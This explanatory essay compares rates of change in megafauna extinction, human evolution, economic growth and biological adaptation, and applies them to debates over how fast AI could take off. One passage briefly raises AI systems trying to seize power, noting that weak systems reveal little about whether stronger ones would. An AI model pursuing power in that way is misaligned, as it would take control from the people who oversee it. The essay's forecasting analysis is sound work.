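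Svenning and colleagues argue that climate can't have been the main cause of the extinctions worldwide. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe, yet large animals survived them. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they disappeared from those continents. Many of the extinct species lived in warm regions or tolerated a wide range of climates, and some survived the ice age and died out in the more stable conditions that followed.

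The spores of fungi that grow on dung provide a separate test, since they become rare when large plant-eaters do. In parts of North America, the spores declined 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sharp cold spell often blamed for the extinctions. One decline in Australia, 41,000 years ago, occurred without a substantial change in climate. In southeastern Brazil, the decline overlapped with a wetter period, so timing alone cannot separate the possible causes there.

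Evidence also comes from the genomes of surviving species. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses them to reconstruct past population sizes, and links the declines to the spread of *Homo sapiens* rather than to climate. According to a summary by Svenning and colleagues, more than 90% of the 139 species examined declined sharply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and larger species declined more.

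Human pressure explains the overall pattern better than climate does, because it accounts for both the staggered dates and the loss of large animals in particular. Climate may still have weakened populations that hunters then wiped out. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review from August 2026, describes the roles of the two as extensively debated and includes environmental change among the influences on species' vulnerability.

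If people were the main cause, the same transition ran at very different speeds for different animals. The ancestors of African elephants shared the continent with *Homo* for more than two million years, or about 80,000 elephant generations. Moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, had no contact with humans until settlers arrived around the thirteenth century. The moa were extinct within a century or two, which is a few dozen moa generations at most. At the typical strength of selection that Akbari and colleagues found in people, a favourable genetic variant takes about 81 generations to double its odds. Hunting probably selects more strongly than that, but a species also has to survive long enough to evolve.

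Human hunting ability grew imperceptibly over hundreds of thousands of years, but it reached New Zealand all at once. As with Hut's coffee cup, the pace of change mattered relative to how quickly those affected could respond. Biologists make this comparison exact with a critical rate of change.

### From apes to AI

The step from ape to human is also a standard example in debates about how quickly AI could improve. The AI researcher Richard Ngo sets out the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Humans became far more capable within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with earlier progress. This supports the idea that AI systems will also start to improve very rapidly at some point.

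Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argues in a 2021 online exchange with Christiano that some small design changes must produce enormous gains in ability. His reasoning is that natural selection turned an ape into a creature able to build nuclear plants by adding relatively few genes. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. In his view, brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics, once people had added some culture.

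The percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows how many genetic changes mattered. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome would not line up simply with another's. That is much larger than the familiar 1% or 2% difference, though some of it reflects repetitive DNA that is hard to compare. The argument only requires that the changes that mattered were few relative to what evolution had already built, which is plausible.

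*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, applies this argument to the timescale of AI research. Animals have been evolving for about 500 million years, and AI research began in 1955. If both moved at the same relative pace, the seven million years between ape and human would correspond to about one year of AI research. An ape-level AI probably could not double the world economy, so there would be no slow economic build-up before human-level AI arrived. Alexander calls the comparison very unlikely and forced. On the same scale, the 12,000 years since farming began would correspond to about 15 hours.

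Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, answered the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for making technology, doing science or building up culture, so simple changes could have made them much better at all three. When selection began to favour these abilities, they improved quickly. But AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start, so they should find simple improvements early and benefit from them in smaller steps. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but has no sales department. Its sales would jump when it opened one, but few companies would lack one in the first place.

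Christiano accepts that abilities can improve suddenly when nobody is aiming at them, and he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His reply depends on the claims that human evolution would have been much less abrupt under steady selection for culture, and that AI developers will not overlook simple, powerful improvements for long. Ngo gives the first claim about a 50% chance of being right and the second about 30%.

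On the first claim, Ngo suggests that culture may be of little use until an animal can copy skills accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure, then

average length of the chain = 1 / (1 − *p*)

If each learner copies the previous one with 90% accuracy, the chain lasts about 10 learners, compared with about 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore greatly increase how much knowledge builds up, even under steady selection. A commenter on Ngo's post replied that some skills are harder to copy than others, such as building a house compared with catching a fish, so each might take off at a different time while the total number rises smoothly. Ngo gives a 45% probability that culture would have been beneficial earlier but evolution did not select for it, 40% that culture was not yet worth having,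 and 15% that cultural skills are too complex to evolve easily.

The second claim looks weaker. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* drew attention to their limits, and neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. Developers also train systems on whatever they can measure, which may differ from what they want. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point. It also argues that if evolution, which moves in small steps, produced a sudden gain in intelligence, some small steps must make a large difference. Developers who aim directly at intelligence might find those steps sooner. But a commenter on that post notes that evolution may have begun to favour intelligence very late and then made fast but steady progress, in which case human origins provide little evidence either way.

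Yudkowsky grants that progress should look somewhat different when people aim at general ability. He objects that Christiano shows only that AI might follow a smoother path, and gives no reason to expect one smooth enough for the world economy to double over four years before much more powerful systems arrive. This is a fair objection to using Christiano's reply as a forecast, but it does not support the opposite forecast. The existence of humans shows that a small change can have a large effect, but not how soon AI developers will find such a change. Alexander was persuaded that the example should not be given much weight.

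Human brains had reached about their modern size well over 100,000 years before farming began, and they have shrunk slightly since the last ice age. The advances that led to nuclear plants and spacecraft therefore came without larger brains. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the human brain was already general enough, but it also means those advances depended on people passing on knowledge over thousands of generations.

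That dependence is the basis of Quintin Pope's objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, and humans gained a great deal once they could pass more of it on. AI developers already train their systems on people's accumulated writing, and they can copy a trained system exactly. If Pope is right, much of the human leap came from removing a limit that AI never had. AI could still improve very quickly for other reasons, such as helping to design its successors, but the speed of human evolution would not be evidence that it will.

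## How gradual change differs from continuous change

Even if AI improves continuously, in the small steps that Christiano expects, those steps may follow one another too quickly for most people to adapt. Writers on AI often use "slow" to mean either continuous or gradual, and some of their disputes result from this ambiguity.

### Continuous, gradual and on trend

A quantity changes continuously if it passes through every intermediate level without a jump. Mathematically, for any amount of change, however small, there is a stretch of time short enough that the quantity changes by less than that amount. Continuity sets no limit on speed, because that stretch can be as short as necessary.

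Change is gradual if the quantity changes only a little within the response time of those who must adapt.

Progress is on trend if it is roughly what one would expect from extrapolating past progress. Judging this requires a record of past progress and a choice of curve to fit to it.

In a hypothetical occupation whose workers need four years to retrain, the share of tasks that machines perform can change continuously or not, and gradually or not, in any combination.

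| | Gradual | Not gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | The share rises steadily by one percentage point a year | The share follows a steep S-curve from 1% to 99% in a month |
| Not continuous | The share jumps by a quarter of a point every three months | The share jumps from 10% to 90% overnight |

The S-curve in the table has the formula

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*kt*))

where *t* is the number of days from the midpoint. Going from 1% to 99% takes 9.19 / *k* days, so a 30-day month requires a *k* of about 0.31. At its steepest, the share rises by *k*/4, which is about 7.7 percentage points a day or a third of a point an hour. Someone who checked every hour would never see a large jump. But a worker who enrolled on a four-year course at the start of the month would finish it almost four years after the old job had disappeared.

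The staircase of quarter-point jumps is discontinuous at every step, but the share rises by only four points during the same course. Much real progress looks like this when examined closely, because companies release products one at a time. For anyone who has to adapt, the size of the steps and the time between them matter more than whether the change is continuous.

Any of the four paths can be on trend or off it. The steady rise of one point a year would be off trend if the share had been flat for a century before that. The month-long S-curve would be on trend in an economy where machines had already taken over a dozen other occupations at that pace.

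### A slow takeoff that ends quickly

Under the common definition, which comes from Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling starts. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast. A forecast that world output will never double in a year doesn't fit easily under either label.

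The definition compares each stage of growth with the stage before and sets no minimum length for the whole process. For example, suppose output follows a hyperbola, so that it is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. Output then doubles each time the number of years left until *T* halves.

| Years left until *T* | Output | Length of the doubling just completed |
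|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | |
| 4 | 200 | 4 years |
| 2 | 400 | 2 years |
| 1 | 800 | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 6 months |

Suppose an economy first doubles in four years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this is a slow takeoff. But all the later doublings together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years. A real economy would stop following this pattern when it reached some physical limit, though it could still grow eightfold in the three and a half years after its first doubling.

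If each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, a curve passes Christiano's test as long as that fraction is at least a quarter. Roodman's curve passes easily because its fraction is about two-thirds. After a four-year doubling, all the remaining doublings would take less than nine years in total.

This explains a common complaint that a "slow takeoff" can be faster than a "fast takeoff". Suppose a second economy also starts at 100, like the one in the table, but grows by 3.5% a year for ten years and then suddenly begins to double every six months. It grows by only about 15% in the four years before the change, so its takeoff is fast. It reaches 1,600 after nearly 12 years, whereas the economy in the table, with its slow takeoff, gets there in seven and a half. A slow takeoff may well arrive sooner in practice, because AI that is already useful can help to develop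 better AI. The label does fit the takeoff itself, which lasts longer once it has begun. But a politician who hears "slow" is likely to conclude there is no hurry, so some critics prefer "smooth" and "sharp".

World output can also be a poor guide to how smoothly the technology is improving. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows steadily but remains too small to affect the world economy until shortly before dominating it, so output takes off fast even though the technology develops slowly.

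A reply to that post works out when this would happen. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. If human output stays at 100, the total rises from 101 to 200 over the preceding four years. Any ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. The total grows by 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100% in successive years, so the economy would look almost normal three years before AI matched human output.

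If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people do. By then, total output has grown by about 50% in four years, or 70% with ordinary growth in human output, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output follows a smooth trend in both cases, and the label changes because of a modest difference in growth rate.

### Measuring jumps in years of progress

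AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, measures a discontinuity by how far ahead of schedule it arrives. For a trend that grows by a fixed amount each year, the calculation is

size in years = (new level − last level) / past progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been two units a year, and a new invention reaches 800. At that rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it equals at least a century of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point clearly breaks from it.

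AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) applies this method to 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, for a total of 88, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event as adding more to some measure of technology than another century on the old trend would have.

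The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead, though it is unclear whether they improved energy per dollar. Other famous advances did not produce a jump of even ten years on the measures examined. They include penicillin, measured by American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Computer chess ratings also had no such jump from 1984 to 2018.

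The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their counts are a loose upper limit on how common jumks are in similar technologies. Even in this sample, large robust discontinuities made up only 14% of total progress on average. Technology mostly advances in smaller steps, which is some reason to expect the same of AI. These findings are of little help in judging whether those steps will come slowly enough for people to adapt.

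A discontinuity can equal more than a century of progress at the previous rate and still be trivial for everyone affected. When the Washington Monument became the tallest structure ever built in 1884, it was less than a tenth taller than the tallest cathedrals, but building heights had been rising so slowly that the few extra metres amounted to a discontinuity of this size. Telecommunications capacity, by contrast, grew enormously between 1840 and 2015 without a jump equal to even ten years of progress.

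The measure also leaves out bends, where progress becomes permanently faster without a jump in level. Shortly after the invention of printing, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. A bend can be harder to adapt to than a jump, because the faster change continues.

A second AI Impacts study, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, considers AI systems that help to improve their successors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) Each improvement might come only slightly faster than the last, so this feedback would not strictly count as a discontinuity, but if it sped up enough, it would look much like one to people living through it. The study finds no convincing argument for a large discontinuity in AI and expresses doubt that the feedback will be unusually strong.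 Someone who accepts its conclusion about discontinuities but rejects its view of the feedback could consistently expect a takeoff lasting a few months.

### Past exceptions to a slow takeoff

AI Impacts also searched economic history for takeoffs that would count as fast on Christiano's definition. Kokotajlo, who worked on the search, extended the definition to any period by checking whether, each time world output doubled in *n* years, it had already completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found two cases where it apparently had not, both around the beginning of farming.

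| Period | Time output took to double | Earlier doubling required for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 6,000 years | Within 24,000 years, which the data do not show |
| 4000–3000 BC | 1,000 years | Within 4,000 years, which the data do not show |

Industrialisation is not on the list because, although growth sped up a great deal, each faster doubling of output followed one that took less than four times as long. In later history, the doubling in the 300 years after 1300 came closest to qualifying. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years to 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the rapid growth that followed may have been a recovery.

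These exceptions depend on very sparse data. In the series Roodman used, the first two figures are 5,000 years apart, so a faster doubling could have occurred between them. Even if the exceptions are real, they show how far the definition is from everyday ideas of speed, because the clearest historical case of a fast takeoff includes a doubling that took 1,000 years, or about 37 generations.

### Which past to extrapolate

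Whether progress is on trend depends on which past trend one extrapolates. By 1820, world output had been doubling about once a century. A forecaster in that year who extrapolated the farming era's doubling time of 860 years would have predicted growth of about 17% over the next two centuries. One who used the more recent pace would have predicted that output would quadruple over the same period, and one who assumed that each doubling would take half as long as the last would have predicted infinite output by 1920.

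According to Roodman's post for Open Philanthropy, world output rose about a hundredfold, from $741 billion in 1820 to $73.6 trillion in 2019. That growth was far faster than in the farming era and much faster than in the eighteenth century, but slower than the hyperbola implied. Because the same growth can be above one trend and below another, "AI progress will stay on trend" predicts very little unless the speaker names the trend.

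AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern*, a giant iron steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbola to the same records. It used records of the Royal Navy's largest warships because it had no long record of all ships. Measuring the *Great Eastern* itself cannot show which curve is right.

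### One accelerating curve or several eras

Researchers who study the whole of economic history disagree about the same choice of curve. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that growth speeds up because more people produce more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. If the growth rate is exactly proportional to output, output follows the hyperbola 1/(*T* − *t*). AI Impacts finds roughly this relationship in De Long's figures. Roodman's exponent of 0.55 makes the acceleration weaker, but his curve still reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047.

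Predictions that growth will become infinite on a particular date have a poor record. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was evidently a joke, but the population growth rate peaked only eight years later and had halved by 2020. A curve that fits the past well can fail once the feedback behind it weakens, as this one did when richer families began to have fewer children.

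Industrialisation also fits the single curve badly. Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than on about 95% of them. He repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, each time including the data up to the previous date, and output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, output would exceed the 90th percentile on three given dates in a row about once in a thousand times.

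In his preferred version of the rival model, with its separate eras, Hanson combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* using the formula

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The parameter *a* sets how sharply the economy switches from one mode to the next. If *a* is 1, the two modes simply add up. If *a* is very large, output equals whichever mode is larger, so the economy changes pace the moment the new mode overtakes the old. As *a* approaches zero, the change of pace becomes very slow. Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. He suggests that the switch to farming was sharp because farming competed with hunting for land and labour and so replaced it. He suggests the switch to industry was slower because industry and farming helped each other, as better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

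A "sharp" switch here is one that takes few doublings, however many years those last. In this formula, the new mode's weight in the overall growth rate rises from 10% to 90% while the new mode doubles 6.34/*a* times relative to the old, which is 2.6 times for farming and 67 for industry. At Hanson's fitted doubling times, the sharp switch to farming lasted about 2,400 years, and the smooth switch to industry takes about 430, from around 1800 to the 2230s.

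Growth since Hanson published his fit in 2000 has cast doubt on its numbers for industry. They imply that output should have doubled within about 13 years, as growth rose toward a permanent rate of nearly 12% a year, but the doubling took 19 years according to Roodman's figures.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for his preferred model, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. This difference is not decisive, because a model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, even when it is wrong. Hanson's model has eight (a level and a growth rate for each of three modes, and a sharpness for each of two switches), while a hyperbola has two or three.

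The data may be too weak to show whether growth accelerated steadily or had a one-off rise around the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also finds that the best-grounded archaeological estimates of population are, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. He thinks a one-off rise fits the evidence at least as well and gives less reason to expect another explosion in growth. He doesn't claim to have established this, and considers everyone largely ignorant about growth before modern times.

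An error in one estimate could account for the early acceleration in population growth. Widely used estimates put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the average doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,140 years after it. If the AD 1 population was actually 50% higher, the average doubling time rose instead, from about 1,670 years to about 2,040.

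Christiano, replying in the comments on Garfinkel's post, accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He still prefers the single curve because it is the simpler model and because growth clearly sped up over several centuries after 1500, when the records are better. He also argues that people take separate eras seriously mainly because they traditionally see farming and industry as distinct revolutions, and that this view is no more reliable than the numbers Garfinkel rejects. Garfinkel replies that a single gradual changeover between two eras would also produce several centuries of acceleration, so the better records fit both accounts. Cold Takes sides cautiously with acceleration, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

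The case for a distinct switch is stronger for farming than for industry. Hanson's parameter and Kokotajlo's exceptions both support this, but they rely on largely the same data, so neither confirms the other. Christiano gives a reason independent of those data. Total food is what people find plus what they grow. If wild food stays roughly constant while farmed food keeps increasing, the total barely changes until farmed food becomes a large part of it, and then growth picks up quickly. Industrialisation has no equally simple explanation. Historians give many causes, and if those causes arrived at different times, growth would have sped up smoothly.

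A forecaster who believes growth follows a single curve can infer from total output that it is likely to speed up again. If history is instead a sequence of eras, the forecaster has to look at separate parts of the economy. Farmed food, for example, was growing fast while it was still a tiny part of the food supply, so anyone measuring it separately could have seen that total growth would speed up.

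### Warning without time

If a technology develops continuously, weaker versions come before stronger ones. Early guns were less accurate and slower to fire than crossbows, and armies learned to use guns and defend against them over centuries of small improvements. Armies had much less opportunity to learn this way with nuclear weapons, because a lump of uranium slightly too small for an explosive chain reaction does not produce a slightly smaller explosion. If AI develops like guns, people can study accidents and misuse while the systems are still weak enough that mistakes are survivable.

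However, a weak system reveals only the problems it already has. A system too weak to seize power provides little evidence about whether a stronger one would try. People also have to notice the warning, which is difficult if developers keep their best systems private.

Even a clear warning may come too late to act on. On the hyperbola, the time since output was half its present level always equals the time left until *T*. When eight years remain, people have had eight years to learn since the economy was half the size, but when one year remains, they have had only one. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law. If it starts with eight years left, output grows by a third before the law passes. If it starts with four years left, output doubles, and with three years left, it triples. Growth is continuous throughout, but it stops being gradual relative to the time the legislature needs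 to respond.

A jump can leave more time to adapt than a continuous change that keeps accelerating, because a pause may follow the jump. When a lasting telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1866, messages that had taken more than a week by ship took minutes. Merchants had no gradual increase in speed to learn from beforehand, but AI Impacts lists no further jump in message speed before 1929, so they had decades to reorganise their trade around the telegraph.

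## The argument that change can be too fast for adaptation

The claim that a transition can outrun adaptation rests on four premises:

1. The transition forces people or institutions to adjust.
2. They can adjust only at a limited rate.
3. The transition goes faster than that.
4. The resulting gap does lasting harm as well as causing passing discomfort.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A weaver who loses a job to a machine and finds an equally good job six months later has suffered temporary hardship, but a weaver who never works again has suffered lasting harm. A transition that caused only temporary hardship would be unpleasant, but people would have adapted to it.

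### Where the premises come from

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that a transition can happen faster than people can adjust to it. His main example from before the Industrial Revolution is Tudor England, where landlords enclosed open fields and common land and turned some of it into sheep pasture. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and the wool supported a growing cloth trade. But turning ploughed land into pasture destroyed houses and farm jobs. Some of the people forced off the land found work in the cloth trade. Polanyi thought that whether the rest could find a new living before they were ruined depended on how fast enclosure went compared with how fast they could adjust.

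Polanyi thinks England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure from the 1490s to the 1640s. Earlier historians had dismissed the laws against enclosure as futile. Governments kept repeating them, which suggested that they did not work. Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and a landlord could sometimes avoid a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. Polanyi replies that a law that fails to stop a change can still slow it, and that this may have been the purpose.

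His logic is sound, but it doesn't show what happened. He gives no figures for how fast enclosure went or how fast it would have gone without the laws, and he concedes that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed it. England may have coped for some other reason, such as the growth of the cloth trade.

When the immediate effect of a change is bad, Polanyi presumes that the final effect is also bad until someone proves otherwise. He reasons that displaced workers can count on new jobs only in a market economy, which Tudor England did not yet have. His presumption is not evidence that people failed to recover.

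In the 1920s the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that machines and factories tend to change first, and that the laws and customs suited to the old ones change years later. He called this delay "cultural lag". His most detailed example was compensation for injuries at work.

American industry grew quickly after about 1850 and injured a great many people. Under the old law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue the employer, who could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, been careless, or been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. Workers' compensation laws replaced these lawsuits with nearly automatic payments. Five states had them in force by the start of 1912, and 40 did by 1920.

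Ogburn judged that the United States had needed workers' compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870 and had largely adopted them by 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. He estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, assuming that the accident rates of the 1910s also applied earlier. He thought compensation would have given employers a reason to prevent some of these deaths, and it would have supported the families of men who died.

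This is good evidence of lasting harm, but weaker evidence that institutions can adjust only at a limited rate. Germany had a compensation law in 1884, so Americans had a working model for more than 25 years before they copied it. Once the states began, most of them acted within a decade. Ogburn's own explanation is partly that workers needed the change but society as a whole had to make it, which suggests that politics caused much of the delay.

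Later critics attacked the whole idea of cultural lag. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, calls it scientifically and theoretically unsound, partly because it assumes that the parts of a culture normally fit together and that change has a proper direction. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the idea stayed popular for so long because it let scholars take sides on social issues while appearing to measure them. This criticism applies to the length of Ogburn's lag, because saying that American law was late from 1850 onward assumes that it should have changed by then, but the number of deaths does not depend on that judgement.

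The journalist and futurist Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that individuals can adapt only so fast. He used "future shock" for the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He credited Ogburn with showing that trouble arises when parts of society change at different rates, and added that the world can also change faster than people can respond. Like Polanyi, he separated the speed of change from its direction, so he thought even a change for the better could come too quickly.

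Toffler had little evidence for such a limit. He admitted that he had found no adequate theory of adaptation and relied partly on anecdotes and informed opinion. He still predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, millions of ordinary people in the richest countries would find it increasingly painful to keep up. He also warned that society was heading for a massive breakdown unless people learned to control the rate of change.

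In APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a futurist who admires *Future Shock* concludes that people proved more adaptable than Toffler expected. Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* argues that the opposite of future shock happened, and that the upheavals of the 1960s came from people rather than machines. Both judge a whole culture broadly, but a massive breakdown should have been easy to see. Its absence could mean that people adapt faster than Toffler thought, that they can tolerate being further behind, or that life changed more slowly than he expected. To tell these apart, we need a clearer account of how the three are related.

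### A model of the adaptation gap

Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* remarks that Polanyi all but specified a mathematical model. A simple version needs three numbers. Conditions move *k* units a year, adapters close a fraction *r* of the gap each year, and *L* is the largest gap they can tolerate without lasting harm. Then

change in the gap per year = *k* − *r* × gap

While the gap is small, adapters close little of it each year, so it grows. As it grows, they close more, until they are closing *k* units a year and the gap stops growing. It therefore tends towards *k*/*r*. If the gap starts at zero,

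gap after *t* years = (*k*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*rt*))

Steady change can continue indefinitely without lasting harm only if *k*/*r* is no larger than *L*, so the critical rate is *r* × *L*.

Suppose adapters close 5% of the gap each year and can tolerate a gap of 20 units. The critical rate is then 0.05 × 20, or one unit a year. If conditions stop changing, the gap halves about every 14 years.

| Change in conditions | Units a year | Largest gap | Result |
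|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units over 80 years | 0.5 | 9.8 | No lasting harm |
| 40 units over 32 years | 1.25 | 20 | Just tolerable |
| 40 units over 20 years | 2 | 25.3 | Passes the tolerance after about 14 years |
| 20 units over 10 years | 2 | 15.7 | No lasting harm |

Speed matters, because a change of 40 units is harmless over 80 years but harmful over 20. Size matters too, because a burst of 20 units at twice the critical rate ends before the gap becomes intolerable.

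In this model, a change no larger than *L* does no lasting harm at any speed, because the gap it opens cannot be larger than the change itself. Larger changes are safe only if they take long enough, at least about 32 years for 40 units and 99 years for 100. A 40-unit change can therefore go a quarter faster than the critical rate, but a 100-unit change can barely exceed it. Whether a transition is too fast depends partly on how much change occurs before it slows down.

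In the model, the further behind people are, the more they adjust each year. This assumption is reasonable up to a point, because a worker whose skills are badly out of date has more reason to retrain. But courses can fill up, as they do in Levy Yeyati's model, and people who are very far behind may give up.

Suppose instead that the fraction closed each year falls steadily from 5% when there is almost no gap to zero when the gap reaches 40. Adapters then make the most progress at a gap of 20, where they close half a unit a year. If conditions keep moving faster than that, adapters fall behind and never catch up. At lower speeds, the outcome depends on how large the gap is at the start. When conditions move 0.4 units a year, a gap that starts below about 29 settles at 11, but one that starts above 29 keeps growing.

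The mathematician Peter Ashwin and his colleagues call this kind of failure rate-induced tipping. In the example, people could adapt to any fixed set of conditions given enough time, and they fail only because conditions keep changing too fast. A standard case from climate research is a model of peat soil, in which microbes give off heat as they break down dead plants. The soil can shed the extra heat if the air warms slowly, but fast enough warming can make it heat up out of control.

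In a more familiar kind of tipping point, the system fails once conditions pass a certain level, however slowly they reach it. Slowing the change only postpones that failure, but it can prevent rate-induced tipping altogether. The case for slowing a transition is therefore much stronger if the danger comes from its speed than if it comes from the conditions it leads to.

### Critical rates in living populations

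Biologists use almost the same model, but with quantities they can measure. In a version that Lynch and Lande published in 1993, natural selection favours one best value of a trait, such as body size, and that best value moves steadily as the environment changes. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives the distance at which the population follows behind. Leaving out the sign, it is

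lag = *k* × *V* / *G*

where *G* is the amount of genetic variation in the trait and *V* is larger when selection against departures from the best value is weaker. The ratio *G*/*V* takes the place of *r*, so this is the formula *k*/*r* again.

*Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* uses a formula from Bürger and Lynch that divides the critical rate by the strength of selection to give the largest lag a population can survive. The tolerance *L* is therefore the lag at which the population only just replaces itself. If selection closes 2% of the lag each generation and the population can survive a lag of five standard deviations, the critical rate is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a standard deviation per generation.

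A tenth was also the usual estimate for real species. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, reviewed the theory and judged that genetic change can rarely be sustained above this rate. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, put the limit lower. They simulated almost 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with realistic characteristics chosen from field studies. In each population, they moved the best value of a trait at a steady speed. The median population lasted 141 generations, or 47 if losing half its members in one generation counts as extinction. About 5% survived all 240,000 generations.

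The survivors typically evolved by about 3% of a standard deviation per generation, or 2% after a correction for their unusually high mutation rates. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species cannot sustain more than 2–4%. Fruit flies in the laboratory have evolved at around 20% per generation for 75 to 90 generations, but the experimenters restored the population to its original size each generation, whereas a wild population would have had to survive the losses.

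At 3% per generation, people would need about 900 years to shift a trait by one standard deviation, far longer than industrialisation took.

These figures leave out ways of coping other than evolution. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* lists three ways a population can persist: moving to a more suitable place, evolving, or adjusting without genetic change (plasticity). According to Kopp and Matuszewski, useful plasticity raises the critical rate because it leaves less change for evolution to deal with. People rely heavily on moving and learning, so the genetic limit is not a limit on human adaptation as a whole.

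After a single sudden change, a population starts to shrink at once, and it survives only if it evolves the ability to grow again before it becomes too small. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Unckless (2008) describes an influential analysis by Gomulkiewicz and Holt that compares the time available with the time needed. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 10% each generation falls to 100 in about 44 generations, while one that starts at 1,000 gets there in 22. A larger population is therefore safer even if it evolves no faster, because it has more time.

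Lindsey and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of speed directly by growing hundreds of populations of *E. coli* while raising the dose of an antibiotic at different rates. Populations were more likely to die out when the dose rose quickly. The researchers then built bacteria with the combinations of mutations that had evolved under slow increases, and found that some of these combinations could not have evolved under fast ones. Slower change had therefore given the bacteria more ways to adapt as well as more time. According to Walters and colleagues (2019), new mutations can keep adaptation going when the environment changes slowly, but when it changes quickly, a population depends on the genetic variation it already has, which can sustain it only for a while.

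Near the critical rate, a small difference in speed can greatly affect how long a population survives. In the simulations in *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016), populations could not keep up and died out within thousands of generations if the environment worsened more often than about once every 150 generations. When it worsened once every 180 generations, they survived much longer on average.

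The final decline can also be abrupt. In the same simulations, populations spent only about 1% of their average lifespan falling from a stable state to extinction. *Failure of the fittest* (2026) attributes a similar sudden collapse in its model to the loss of the best-adapted type, which leaves only poorly adapted individuals. Pagel and colleagues warn that a population may seem to be keeping up with its environment because it is changing steadily, even as it falls further behind.

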